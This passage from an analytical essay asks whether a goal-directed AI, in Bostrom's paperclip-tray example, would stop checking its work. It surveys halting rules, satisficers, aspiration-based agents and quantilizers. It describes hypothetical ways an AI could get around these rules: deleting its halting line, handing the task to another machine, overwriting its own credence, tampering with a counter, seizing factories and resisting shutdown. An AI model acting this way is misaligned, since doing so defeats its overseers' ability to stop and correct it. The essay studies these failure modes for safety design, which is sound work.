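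The first theorem concerns an agent that is indifferent to a region and has an optimal strategy that leaves enough resources free for a cheap lunch there. Such an agent has at least one optimal strategy that acts in the region to gain resources. The second theorem has a stronger condition and shows that every optimal strategy takes the region's resources if they would allow a strictly better outcome than the agent could achieve without them.

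The agent in this model knows what its actions will do, so to apply the theorems to the paperclip AI, we have to treat its probability of success as its utility. If the AI faces no penalty for acting and is certain that its tray is right, the first theorem applies, so seizing resources is as good as stopping but no better. If it is still in doubt and could use the resources to reduce that doubt, the second theorem applies.

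Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a universe of bits. The agent can burn a bit in any region to gain a unit of energy, and can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If there are enough 0s in those regions, it burns all the bits, or all but one, in any region it doesn't care about. If we instead give it the goal of setting 32 particular bits to 1, it needs at most 32 units of energy. Halting afterwards is one of its best strategies, because it can't be mistaken about a bit, but burning every other bit in the universe is equally good.

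A designer could settle such ties by making "stop" the default. This wouldn't help with an exact reasoner that is still in doubt, because checking is better by some tiny amount and so there is no tie. It would help with a program that stores its expected utilities as ordinary floating-point numbers. In the cost-free example, the doubt after 15 rounds is 10⁻¹⁷, so the program would round the values of stopping and checking to exactly 1 and halt by default.

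### Whether the AI has to maximise

The third premise is that the AI compares all its options and chooses the best. Commenters on *A Little Puzzle about Termination* pointed out that most software doesn't do this. A designer can also have an AI count its goal as met once the probability of success reaches some threshold below 1. Even for an AI that tries to maximise, Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that literal maximisation is intractable in any realistic environment, and that their theorems may have little bearing on the strategies a particular limited program would find.

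This matters more for a tenth check than for a first one. To work out that the tenth check is worth 10⁻¹¹, the AI has to estimate tiny probabilities of faults, repairs and accidents, and then compare the result with its other options. A limited program can't do this for every possible action, so it needs a rule for when to stop deliberating and act, and that rule might well make it ignore differences of 10⁻¹¹. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that if a perfect maximiser would strip a region of its resources, a sufficiently powerful approximation very probably would too, if it could work out how. That seems reasonable when the resources make a large difference to the outcome. It is much less convincing when the only gain is a tiny increase in probability, because an approximation is most likely to choose differently from a perfect maximiser when the options are almost equal.

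### Costs that fall

The quantity c measures how much a round of checking sets back what the AI values. Every check uses energy and wears out equipment, but if the AI values only the tray, the loss of a joule matters to it only if it needs that joule for the tray. One commenter under *Superintelligence 12* remarks that nobody would pay the electricity bill of an AI that never stopped optimising. That bill enters the AI's calculation only if the designer puts it there, or if the AI expects the owner to cut the power before it has finished. An owner who can cut the power can end the checking whether or not the AI has a reason to stop.

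Even if an AI does put some value on resources, Bostrom thinks the process of adding safeguards "might well continue indefinitely" despite steeply declining returns. He expects resources to become radically easier to acquire as technology matures, and to keep getting easier. In his example, an advanced AI builds a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that travels to other star systems and makes copies of itself from what it finds there. The AI only has to produce the first successful probe, and the copies then gather resources across much of the observable universe.

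A falling cost keeps the AI checking for ever only if it reaches zero or falls at least as fast as the benefit. In the example, the benefit of a round falls to a tenth each time, so the cost would have to fall at least tenfold per round too. If the cost starts at 10⁻⁹ and only halves with every round, the AI stops after ten rounds instead of seven.

Bostrom considers a similar worry about an agent that discounts the future, and so values resources less the later it obtains them. He answers that expansion remains worthwhile because the agent discounts later costs by the same factor. He is right, since discounting multiplies both sides of the inequality by the same number and does not change which side is larger. But the benefit of checking also falls because less doubt remains, and the discount on costs does not make up for that.

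The probe avoids this difficulty because the AI spends resources on it only once. But all the rounds the AI could ever run can raise its chance of success by at most e, the remaining doubt. After seven rounds, e is 10⁻⁹, so the AI would launch the probe only if everything it lost by doing so were worth less to it than a billionth of the value of the paperclips. Bostrom gives good reasons to think that an advanced AI would lose little by launching probes, but he doesn't show that the loss would be that small.

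In a draft on whether advanced AIs would tend to seek power and resources, Gallow questions whether anyone can say in advance that costs fall as intelligence rises. A cost is something an agent doesn't want, so a claim about what a superintelligence would find costly is a claim about its desires. Bostrom himself warns against assuming that those desires would resemble ours. Gallow also distinguishes between having something and pursuing it. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, by Thorstad, makes the same distinction.

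The distinction is important for AIs whose goals we don't know, but it is a weaker objection to the footnote, where Bostrom specifies the goal and says there are no relevant downsides. The footnote shows that an AI with a tiny goal could seek unlimited resources. Showing that an AI probably will do so would require a different argument, about the goals AIs are likely to have.

### Other things to do

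People stop checking their front doors because they have to get to work. When an agent has several goals, time spent on one is time it can't spend on the others, so c is positive even if energy is free. If the AI could use the time one round takes to raise its expected utility by 10⁻⁹ in some other way, it would stop checking the tray after seven rounds. Bostrom's condition about alternative actions allows for this.

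Whether another goal ends the checking for good depends on the goal. Suppose the AI also has to post a letter and sweep a floor. It would do both fairly soon, and would then have three small doubts to work on instead of one. More goals of this kind only postpone the point at which the AI has nothing left to do but check.

Adding a goal without an upper limit is a better way to stop the recounting. If the AI also values every further digit of pi that it calculates equally, there is always another digit worth calculating, and at some point that is worth more than recounting the clips. But the world might be worse off, because the AI would have a stronger reason to acquire computers than it had with the paperclip goal alone.

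The most effective competing goal would be one that conflicts directly with taking resources, such as preserving the Earth's forests. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent with a mild preference about a region will still exploit it if the resources there are worth more to it than the preference. The paperclip AI can't gain more than its remaining doubt, so after seven rounds it would leave the forests alone if it valued them at more than a billionth of a successful tray. A paperclip maximiser, which tries to make as many clips as possible, could gain a great deal of utility from the same land, so a preference that weak would not restrain it.

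An AI with no such preference might still leave the Earth alone if there were easier resources elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this is unlikely, because an agent can take both. They note that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter, so the Earth would remain attractive unless using it took more resources than it yielded. This is a strong reply for an AI that values every joule, but for one that has a tray of paperclips and a doubt of 10⁻⁹ about whether its task is complete, the reply depends on premise 4 being exactly true.

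### Milk, deadlines and repairs

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose only desire is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. She seems to have no need to improve her mind, develop new technology or hoard resources, and doing any of these things would only delay the delivery.

This seems right about what Sia does before delivering the milk, but she still has to decide what to do afterwards. She might have gone to the wrong house, or the carton might contain cream. If she has failed, she can go back to the store. The second carton would be late, but late milk still has some value if the goal is "as soon as possible", so r is above 0. If Sia has nothing else to do and checking has no downside, she has the same reason to check the milk as the AI does to check its tray.

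If the instruction were instead "deliver a quart of milk in the next ten minutes", Sia would seem to have no reason to check once the ten minutes were up. The deadline makes a difference because it removes the possibility of repair. If she finds out at minute eleven that the milk never arrived, she can no longer deliver it in time. Since r is then 0, e·d·r is 0 however large e is, so Sia could be only 60% confident that she succeeded and still have no reason to check. The difference can't be explained by the fact that the milk has either arrived by then or it hasn't, because that was also true at any moment after the first delivery, and in both cases Sia may be unsure which it is.

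The deadline doesn't restrict what she does before it. If she delivers the milk after four minutes, she has six minutes left for checks and spare cartons. At one round a minute, with the figures used above, she would reduce her doubt from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million. A machine that could do enormous things in six minutes might have a reason to do them. *Superintelligence 12* correctly makes the more modest claim that short time horizons make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable, because few projects that begin with building a factory would produce anything useful before minute ten.

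Sia can tell that the ten minutes have passed only by checking a clock, and the theorem about finite evidence applies to the clock's readings too. Suppose she assigns a probability of one in a million to the clock being fast, with enough time left for another trip. Then r is about a millionth of what it was. With e at 0.01, another round is worth about 9 × 10⁻⁹, so she would set off for the store again if she had no costs, but a cost of 10⁻⁸ would be enough to keep her at home.

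A designer could remove Sia's doubt about whether the deadline has passed by defining the goal in terms of her clock's reading, so that she has to deliver the milk before the clock shows 10:10. This works if she can be certain of what the clock shows. But a faulty clock would then make her stop too early or too late.

### Provoking resistance

An AI that tried to turn the planet into inspection equipment would probably meet opposition, and someone might destroy the clips. This risk is part of h in the inequality. After seven harmless rounds, further checking can raise the chance of success by at most 10⁻⁹, so a project with a one in a million chance of getting the clips destroyed would do at least a thousand times more harm than good.

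This objection depends on the AI still having something to lose. If its goal is for the tray to hold 32 good clips, people can spoil the result by destroying them. If its goal is only to have made 32 good clips at some time, later damage doesn't matter and h is 0. Under either goal, the AI loses little if people switch it off and leave the clips alone, because it loses only its remaining chances to check, which are worth no more than 10⁻⁹.

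If people switch off an AI that has to make 32 clips every year, it also fails to make all the later batches. It therefore has a much stronger reason not to provoke anyone for the sake of recounting this year's clips. But each new batch brings new doubts to reduce, so the AI never runs out of worthwhile checks.

Bostrom could answer that a sufficiently powerful AI would have little to fear from resistance. The threat of interference can also be a reason to acquire resources, and he mentions backup systems and perimeter defences among their uses. If the AI thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody would throw its paperclips away, guarding them would be worth up to a million times more than removing a doubt of 10⁻⁹ about the count. Whether the AI should build defences or avoid attention depends on how likely each is to start a fight, which we can't work out from the paperclip example.

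Quiet checks carry hardly any of this risk. Recounting the clips in the workshop provokes nobody, so an AI trying to avoid resistance would give up the largest projects first and might keep recounting for years, wasting only some electricity. For over-verification to become dangerous, the AI would need to have a doubt that only a large project could reduce, and to care about so little else that raising its confidence by the last billionth was worth the effort.

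## Goals and stopping rules that ask for less than certainty

The paperclip AI keeps recounting because it values any reduction in its doubt. Most people first suggest asking for less than certainty. The owner could ask for 32 paperclips with a probability of at least 0.99, which one "pass" from the camera would be enough to reach. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* raises the difficulty that an AI that can't be certain the tray is good may also be unable to be certain that its credence is at least 0.99. It might then check its own credence, then its confidence in that check, and so on without end.

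Whether this regress arises depends on the design, because "achieve G with probability p" can describe three different machines:

- **A halting line.** The program contains an instruction that compares the AI's credence in G with p and shuts the program down once the credence is higher. The AI's goal is still G.
- **A credence goal.** The AI's utility is 1 if its credence in G reaches p, and 0 otherwise.
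- **A satisficer.** The AI accepts any plan that gives G a probability of at least p.

### The regress of certainty about certainty

According to the post, the AI has to be p-certain but doesn't have to know that it is. This is right for a halting line. After one "pass", the program has the number 0.9989 in memory, compares it with 0.99 and ends. A thermostat turns off the heating at 20 degrees in the same way, without assessing whether its thermometer is accurate. A memory fault could occasionally make the program halt too early or too late, but the comparison doesn't account for that possibility, so the risk doesn't lead to more checking.

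The answer also works for a satisficer, which compares its estimate of a plan's chance of success with p and doesn't need to judge how accurate that estimate is.

The answer fails for a credence goal because the AI chooses actions by how likely they are to bring its credence to 0.99, so any doubt about what its credence is affects its choices. If it treats its memory as another fallible instrument, it has the same reason to recheck its memory as Bostrom's AI has to recheck the tray. One commenter points out that a designer can build a Bayesian agent to be certain of its own probabilities, which would stop the regress. Another doubts that this certainty would last in an AI that rewrites its own code.

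Another comment suggests a stricter condition, that the AI assign a probability below f to the chance of success being less than p. In the camera example, this means limiting the probability that the camera is stuck, since a "pass" from a stuck camera leaves the tray's chance of success at 0.9. After one "pass", the probability that the camera is stuck is about 1 in 9,000. The condition adds a second comparison but doesn't restart the regress.

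### How high to set the threshold

Suppose the AI halts only when its credence is at least p. It then expects at least a fraction p of the trays it halts on to be good, because that expected fraction is an average of credences that are all at least p. If the AI's model of the camera is wrong, the real fraction may be lower.

Even a threshold below 1 can be impossible to reach. The table shows how many passes in a row the AI needs from a camera that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being stuck.

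| Threshold | Odds needed | Passes in a row needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 1 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 to 1 | 2 |
| 0.99999 | 99,999 to 1 | No number is enough |

Passes alone never bring the odds above about 86,000 to 1. So with a threshold of 0.99999, the AI would keep looking at a good tray until a mistaken "fail" showed that the camera wasn't stuck, which takes about a hundred looks on average. If the camera is stuck, the AI keeps looking forever, even though its owner asked for less than certainty.

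*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) reports a similar effect in a learner that repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown payoffs. The learner scores each action by multiplying its share of past trials by how far its payoff is above or below a satisfaction level. If that level is too high, the learner never settles on one action. Suppose two actions pay 0.6 and 0.5 on average. With a level of 0.55, the better action has a positive score that grows with use, so the learner sticks with it. With a level of 0.8, both scores are negative, and using an action more makes its score worse, so the learner keeps dividing its trials 60 to 40 indefinitely.

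The economist Herbert Simon, who introduced satisficing in the 1950s, allowed for this. His decision-makers lower their aspiration level when they find it hard to reach, as *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) explains. An AI could do the same, but its owner would have to accept a less reliable tray.

### Getting round the halting line

A line of code that halts the program doesn't change the AI's goal. The AI still prefers a 0.99999 chance of success to 0.9989, but the program ends before it can reach the higher probability. A commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination* thinks the line would work for an AI that can't improve itself and doesn't know about the line. An AI that knows about it might look for ways around it, much as people try to work around their own weaknesses.

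One way would be to plan ahead. The AI's prior of 0.9 doesn't trigger the line, so if it had no reason to save time or materials, it could spend years building a better camera before taking its first look. Its credence in the tray would stay at 0.9 throughout, and a single "pass" would then take it far beyond the threshold. The line wouldn't prevent this, because it only limits what the AI does after reaching 0.99.

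An AI that can rewrite itself could delete the line, and the commenter expects that it would. Even a tiny gain is reason enough if deleting the line has no drawback or risk.

The AI could also leave its termination instruction unchanged and build another machine to continue checking. Another commenter asks what "terminate" should cover then. If it covers only machines running the same code, the AI could avoid the rule by changing the code slightly. If it covers every machine the AI programs, the AI might persuade a person to program one. If it covers everything the AI has influenced, an AI that followed the rule literally would also have to stop the people around it.

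A designer could instead make halting part of the AI's goal. One commenter suggests "make 32 paperclips, and halt as quickly as possible". The AI would then have no reason to delete the line of code that makes it halt, and would stop once halting was worth more to it than reducing its remaining doubt. The designer would have to choose how heavily to penalize time. If the penalty is too large, the AI halts before making any paperclips.

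### Rewarding the AI for its confidence

An AI whose goal is to reach credence p has no reason to raise its credence further, but it has a reason to deceive itself. Suppose it has one tray that it can't replace, a credence of 0.9 that the tray is good, and a utility of 1 if that credence ever reaches 0.99. Under honest checking, its expected future credence stays at 0.9, so its chance of reaching 0.99 is at most 0.9 / 0.99, or about 91%, whereas overwriting the stored number would always succeed.

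An AI whose goal is good paperclips doesn't have this incentive to overwrite its credence. It judges that plan by its current credences, which imply a 1 in 10 chance that the tray will still be bad afterwards. The AI with a credence goal uses the same credences and correctly predicts that overwriting will achieve its goal.

Writers on AI call this wireheading, which *Superintelligence 12* describes as an AI manipulating a reward signal to satisfy a goal about that signal. The commenter who discussed the halting line raises the same objection to putting "P(G) > p" in the utility function, and adds that this goal would conflict with the AI's usual reasons for wanting accurate beliefs.

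A credence goal can cause trouble even if the AI can't edit its memory. If the goal is to keep the credence above 0.99 from now on, an AI that has reached 0.9989 would cover the lens, because another look wouldn't help it meet the goal and could lower the credence below 0.99.

### Plans that are good enough

A satisficer's goal concerns the tray, so it has no such reason to cover the lens, but it may accept far too many plans. Suppose p is 0.99 and the AI has three plans. Stopping now succeeds with probability 0.995, one more check raises that to 0.9995, and seizing every factory on Earth to build inspection equipment raises it to 0.9999999. All three exceed p, so a satisficer may choose any of them, including seizing the factories. A maximiser with no penalty for any action would have to seize them.

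The definition doesn't determine which plan the AI carries out. *Satisficer*, a LessWrong index page, lists a 2015 post by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong titled "Satisficers' undefined behaviour". A commenter under *A Little Puzzle about Termination* has the AI choose at random among the plans that qualify, perhaps with a preference for doing nothing. If no plan qualifies, the AI maximises its chance of success.

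The preference for doing nothing solves the problem once stopping has at least a 0.99 chance of success, but before then the fallback can be dangerous. At the AI's prior of 0.9, stopping has a 0.9 chance of success, and inspecting once and replacing a failed batch has a 0.9882 chance, so neither reaches 0.99. If the only other plan the AI considers is to seize the factories, it will do so. Considering one more plan, inspecting each new batch until one passes, would prevent this, because that plan has a 0.9989 chance of success.

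Simon's own account of satisficing has a more definite rule. His decision-makers often examine options one at a time and take one that is good enough without looking for the best. An AI following this rule that considered stopping first would stop, and would never evaluate the plan to seize the factories. This seems a better design than choosing at random because a designer can control the order of the search, though the designer has to put the harmless plans first.

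*Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes a similar learning rule that stops exploring as soon as it finds an action above its aspiration level. The learner can observe how far its rewards fall short of that level, but not how far they fall short of the best possible rewards, which it doesn't know. A satisficer can therefore tell from its own estimates when it has done enough, whereas a maximiser can't be sure it has considered every option.

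Newer work applies satisficing to language models and the agents built on them. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes treating an agent's decision to stop as one of several ways it divides limited resources in pursuit of a goal. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign, a method that steers a model's answers without retraining it. It optimises one objective and requires the others only to meet a threshold. Under certain assumptions, the paper bounds how far the result can fall short of the best. The paper leaves open whether the method reduces reward over-optimisation, in which a model scores ever higher on an imperfect measure while its answers get worse. If an AI used this method to maximise the probability that the tray is good, it would still have a reason to keep checking, up to the limits set by the other thresholds.

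### Whether satisficers want to become maximisers

Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer which can modify itself is likely to be as dangerous as a maximiser. His satisficer is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. If each paperclip is worth 1 and the level is 9, it is content when it is 90% sure that it has made ten. Armstrong starts from an inequality, in which U is the utility function and E is the expected value:

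E(U, if there is an agent maximising U) ≥ E(U, if there is an agent satisficing U)

This holds because a maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. Armstrong allows an exception for cases where other agents penalise maximisers. If the satisficer has a strategy that meets its target, it could also meet the target by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the strategy to that maximiser, which would do at least as well. This is the easier option when the strategy is complicated and self-modification is easy.

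This shows that becoming a maximiser is an acceptable plan for a satisficer, but it doesn't show that the satisficer prefers it. A commenter objects that an agent already above its target has no reason to change. Armstrong replies that becoming a maximiser would meet the target, whereas remaining a satisficer might not, because a satisficer content to stay as it is would never get anything done. The reply has some force before the paperclips exist, but once stopping has a 0.995 chance of success, stopping meets the target too.

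In one example from the comments, a satisficer has to modify herself to meet her target. Sally, who has a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 paperclips or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. If she turned herself into a maximiser before the toss, she would refuse the 9 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets it.

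Sally has to rewrite herself only because she judges each choice separately. If she could choose a whole strategy before the toss and keep to it, "refuse the 9" would meet her target without any change to her code. Armstrong concluded that satisficers that choose this way would already behave like maximisers in many situations. That is true here, but only because Sally's target is the most she can achieve. As a commenter replied, when several strategies meet the target, the satisficer can still choose among them by its original rule.

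Armstrong distinguishes his satisficer from an agent that wants at least a set number of paperclips and places no value on extra ones. That agent is a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and it might count its clips obsessively, like Bostrom's AI. Armstrong's satisficer, with a target of 9 expected paperclips, could accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10, even though it would almost certainly get none. The bounded maximiser would reject this gamble in favour of 9 guaranteed clips. This problem doesn't arise for a yes-or-no goal like the good tray, because expected utility then equals the probability of success.

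Other commenters worry more about delegation than about self-modification. A satisficer might build a maximiser to do the job, and the maximiser could keep going after the satisficer's goal had been met. Armstrong agrees that it would be very tricky to write a rule against becoming or unleashing a maximiser "or something similar".

His argument therefore shows that a threshold alone doesn't rule out maximising. How often satisficers would build a maximiser depends on how they search for plans and on whether building one is easier than doing the task. Bending wire into 32 paperclips is surely easier than building a maximiser, but if nobody knows how to do a task, handing it to a powerful optimiser might be one of the first workable plans an AI finds.

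### Goals defined on readings

A designer could avoid the AI's doubt about the tray by giving it a goal it can observe directly, such as "the counter shows 32". This AI could be certain of success, like the AI that only wanted its register to read "pass", but it could also succeed by changing the counter.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses a framework that describes this problem precisely. The agent observes a visible reward, while its designer cares about a hidden measure of performance. The safety gap is the expected total visible reward minus the expected total hidden performance. Suppose the visible reward is 1 if the counter shows 32, and the hidden performance is 1 if there really are 32 good clips. If the counter is as accurate as the camera and the AI stops at a "pass", the expected gap is about 1 in 892. If the AI makes no clips and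 sets the counter to 32, it observes the same reward, but the gap is 1.

The AI would have a reason to prefer tampering, because an honest first batch makes the counter show 32 with probability 0.892, while changing the counter directly might work almost every time and need no wire. Several independent counters, or one that the AI can't reach, would make tampering harder but wouldn't remove the incentive. A credence goal has the same flaw, except that the reading the AI would tamper with is in its own memory.

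Even certainty about the reading doesn't guarantee that the AI will stop. If the goal is for the counter to keep showing 32, the AI has a reason to guard it against faults and people who might reset it. If the goal had a deadline, the AI would have no such reason once the deadline had passed, as with Sia and the milk.

It is safer to use the counter's reading only in the halting line and leave the AI's goal as making good paperclips. Setting the counter to 32 by hand would then shut the program down before the AI had achieved its goal. But an AI that wanted to continue would have an incentive to stop the counter from reaching 32.

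### Aspiration-based agents

The most developed recent attempt to design agents that don't maximise is a project called SatisfIA, which gives an agent constraints to meet, called aspirations. *Aspiration-based designs 1: informal introduction* sets out the project's working hypotheses. One is that nobody should allow a highly capable AI to maximise any function of the state of the world. Another is that people must write the AI's decision procedure by hand rather than let it emerge from training, which rules out an agent consisting of a single large neural network. The project described itself as exploratory and without clear conclusions.

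Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) formalize this approach in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. The agent has one or more evaluation metrics, and its aspiration is a set of acceptable expected totals. For an order of ten pieces of fruit at no more than a euro each, the metrics would be the number of oranges, the number of apples and the amount spent. Before each action, the agent works out which expected totals are still achievable. It then chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, and a new aspiration for the remaining steps, so that the original aspiration can still be met.

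Dima and colleagues prove that this procedure meets any achievable aspiration in expectation. The proof assumes that the agent has a correct model of its environment and always knows what state the environment is in. It also assumes a finite number of states, none of which can recur.

Two of these assumptions matter for the paperclip AI. If there are finitely many states and none can recur, every run has to end after a limited number of steps. The environment therefore stops the AI, so the theorem can't show that it would choose to stop checking. The theorem also assumes that the AI always knows the state of its environment, which leaves it no doubt about the tray. A designer could restore the doubt by treating the AI's record of reports as the state and its final credence as the metric, since the expected final credence equals the probability of success. But ten looks produce 1,024 possible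 records, and the number doubles with each further look.

The paper explains how to express threshold goals. If the metric is 1 when the tray is good and 0 when it isn't, its expected value is the probability of success, so a goal of "at least 0.99" becomes the interval from 0.99 to 1. The agent starts out as a kind of satisficer, but the procedure can shrink this interval along the way. Dima and colleagues point out that the agent then avoids maximising in more situations than a satisficer would.

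Lowering the top of the interval still doesn't rule out extreme plans. Suppose the aspiration is between 0.99 and 0.996, and the agent has provisionally chosen to seize the factories, which succeeds with probability 0.9999999. This is too high, so the procedure mixes in an action that lowers the average. If that action is to scrap the tray, the agent can meet the aspiration in expectation by seizing the factories with probability 0.996 and scrapping the tray with probability 0.004.

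A second metric can prevent this. Dima and colleagues allow aspirations that require some events to be likely and others to be unlikely, so the designer could ask for a good tray with probability at least 0.99 and a seized factory with probability at most 0.001. This works for harms the designer anticipates. For other harms, they propose general criteria for choosing among acceptable actions, such as staying close to a default behavior or avoiding states from which the agent could make the world very unpredictable. They don't prove that these criteria make an agent safe. They also conjecture, based on numerical experiments, that the number of rounds needed for one step of the preparation grows in proportion to the number of metrics.

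SatisfIA answers Armstrong largely by assuming that the agent's decision procedure is fixed. The agent then can't turn itself into a maximiser, but it might still cause another machine to maximise. The project's introduction mentions this possibility in a footnote and leaves it out of scope.

Jobst Heitzig, one of the project's founders, has since worked on an objective that an agent does try to increase, though only softly. The objective measures people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025) first proposed this approach in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, suggesting that it might be safer than maximising a utility function directly. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, make the probability of each action proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the action's value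 on this measure and β sets how strongly the agent favours high values. They limit β because the agent's model may be wrong and their measure almost certainly misses something important about power.

Softness wouldn't restrain the paperclip AI if Q were simply its probability of success. The values of its three plans are so close that, with β at 10, it would choose each one, including seizing the factories, about a third of the time. The objective of Heitzig and Potham's agent, rather than its softness, would give it a reason to leave the factories alone, because seizing them would reduce what people can do.

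Heitzig and Potham prove that their axioms lead to particular formulas and derive the agent's likely behaviour in several very simple situations. Their wider claims, such as that the agent would follow social norms, are hypotheses, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find flaws in the approach. One uncomfortable result is that, in most versions of one model, the agent lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it.

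In one simple example, a person orders the agent to do A or B, but gives the wrong order, or the wrong answer to a request for confirmation, 10% of the time. Each request takes one step, and the agent counts a goal as worth 1% less for every step of delay. If the agent obeys at once, the person's ability to get the intended result scores 0.891. One confirmation raises this to 0.964, but a second lowers it to 0.958, so the agent asks once and then obeys. If the discount per step were one part in a million, it would ask five times. As the discount approaches zero, the best number of confirmations grows without limit.

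## Limits on optimisation, side effects and small probabilities

A designer can also change how the AI acts on small doubts, without changing its goal or the doubts themselves. The AI could pick at random from the better plans, lose utility for side effects, or ignore probabilities below a set level. To compare these proposals, take the earlier case in which the AI begins with a doubt of 1 in 100 about the tray. Each round of checking and repair cuts the doubt to a tenth of its previous level without losing any utility, so a maximiser never stops.

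### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer needs a base distribution, a list of plans with trusted probabilities, such as how likely a human worker is to choose each one. It ranks the plans by expected utility and keeps the top plans whose base probabilities add up to q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. When q is 1, it imitates the workers. As q approaches 0, it approaches a maximiser restricted to plans that a worker might choose.

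Picking only from the kept plans divides their base probabilities by q, and every other plan gets probability 0. This gives a bound, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves formally:

probability of choosing a plan ≤ base probability of the plan / q

Suppose one worker in a million would respond to the order by seizing factories to build inspection equipment. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer does this with probability at most 10⁻⁴, however highly it ranks the plan. For the same reason, if a plan can have hidden harms but no hidden benefits, the quantilizer's expected hidden harm is at most 100 times the workers' average. No other strategy with the same expected utility has a better guarantee.

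Whether the quantilizer stops depends on the options it chooses between. Suppose workers have a 5% chance of running another round of checks, and the same chance again after each further round. Only 1 worker in 400 then runs two or more further rounds. If the quantilizer chooses a whole plan at the start, with q at 0.01, it runs one further round three-quarters of the time and two or more a quarter of the time. Every worker stops eventually, so checking for ever has a base probability of 0, and the quantilizer never chooses it. Its average doubt when it stops is about 1 in 1,300, compared with 1 in 105 for the workers.

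If the quantilizer instead decides after each round whether to run another, it never stops. "Another round" has a base probability of 0.05 and a slightly higher expected utility than stopping, so it fills the top 1% every time. The bound on unusual plans fails in the same way. A plan to seize the factories might have three steps, each of which 1 in 100 workers would take after completing any earlier steps. The plan's base probability is 10⁻⁶, but a quantilizer that chooses one step at a time could take all three with certainty. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

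### Whether the base distribution is safe

Even for a single choice, the bound is only as good as the base distribution. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, whose base probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. An imperfect measure scores them at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rare, worst output gets the highest score. A quantilizer that uses this measure would produce the following average quality.

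| q | Chance of the worst output | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 or less | 1 | 0.40 |

Some selection helps here because the measure is wrong mainly about a rare output. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example where the measure is most wrong about a common output, so the true reward falls from the start as selection favours that output. One method in the example, even though it is kept within set bounds, reaches a score of 0.870 but a true reward of only 0.042, compared with about 0.31 for the base distribution.

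Carey finds that quantilizing gives the best guarantee if a plan can be much worse than it looks but not much better. If hidden losses are limited and hidden benefits aren't, either maximising or plain imitation gives a better guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation gives any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* adds that even in the first case, imitation is best unless some fairly common plans do much better than average.

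The paperclip task is a poor candidate by this standard. Compared with using the workers, choosing a whole plan with q at 0.01 makes a good tray about 0.9 percentage points more likely, but it also raises the chance of seizing the factories from one in a million to one in 10,000. The owner does better with the workers if seizing the factories is more than about 89 times as bad as delivering a bad tray, which it surely is.

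In Carey's experiments, agents learned three simple simulated tasks from human demonstrations. Agents that maximised the stated reward gamed it in all three. At pinball, one trapped the ball between two bumpers and scored points indefinitely. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers every time. Compared with plain imitation, they did clearly better only in a task with a hopping robot and somewhat worse at pinball, although the theoretical guarantee applies to pinball and not to the hopping robot.

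A designer who doesn't know the workers' probabilities might train a Bayesian model to predict them. But much as in the theorem about finite evidence, however many examples of good behaviour its data contains, the model can't rule out that workers would behave differently in a situation none of them has faced. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that an optimising agent can exploit this. They study agents that a designer keeps close to such a model by limiting their KL divergence from it, which is the amount of evidence an agent's behaviour is expected to give that the agent, not the model, is choosing the actions.

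Cohen and his co-authors prove that once something unprecedented happens, some nearly reward-maximising policy lies within a modest divergence of the model. The size of that divergence depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that can describe the event and the reward. More training data hardly helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring. In a test on a language model, the agent exploited the model's tendency to keep assigning some probability to simple behaviour, and the results were bad but not catastrophic.

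Cohen and colleagues call quantilization closely related, though their theorem doesn't cover it, and the problem carries over easily. If the model assigns a 1% probability to workers seizing the factories in some new situation, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 that ranks this plan highest will carry it out every time. They propose an imitator that asks for help when uncertain, but nobody can yet compute it, so its performance is untested.

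Limiting what an agent can do is another way to restrain optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in a formal model, that a capable enough maximiser causes a catastrophe unless its stated reward carries an astronomical amount of information about the true one. An agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can improve on the status quo even with a rough reward. "Make 32 good paperclips" is a very rough statement of what an owner wants, since it leaves out what happens to other people's factories.

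### Penalties for side effects

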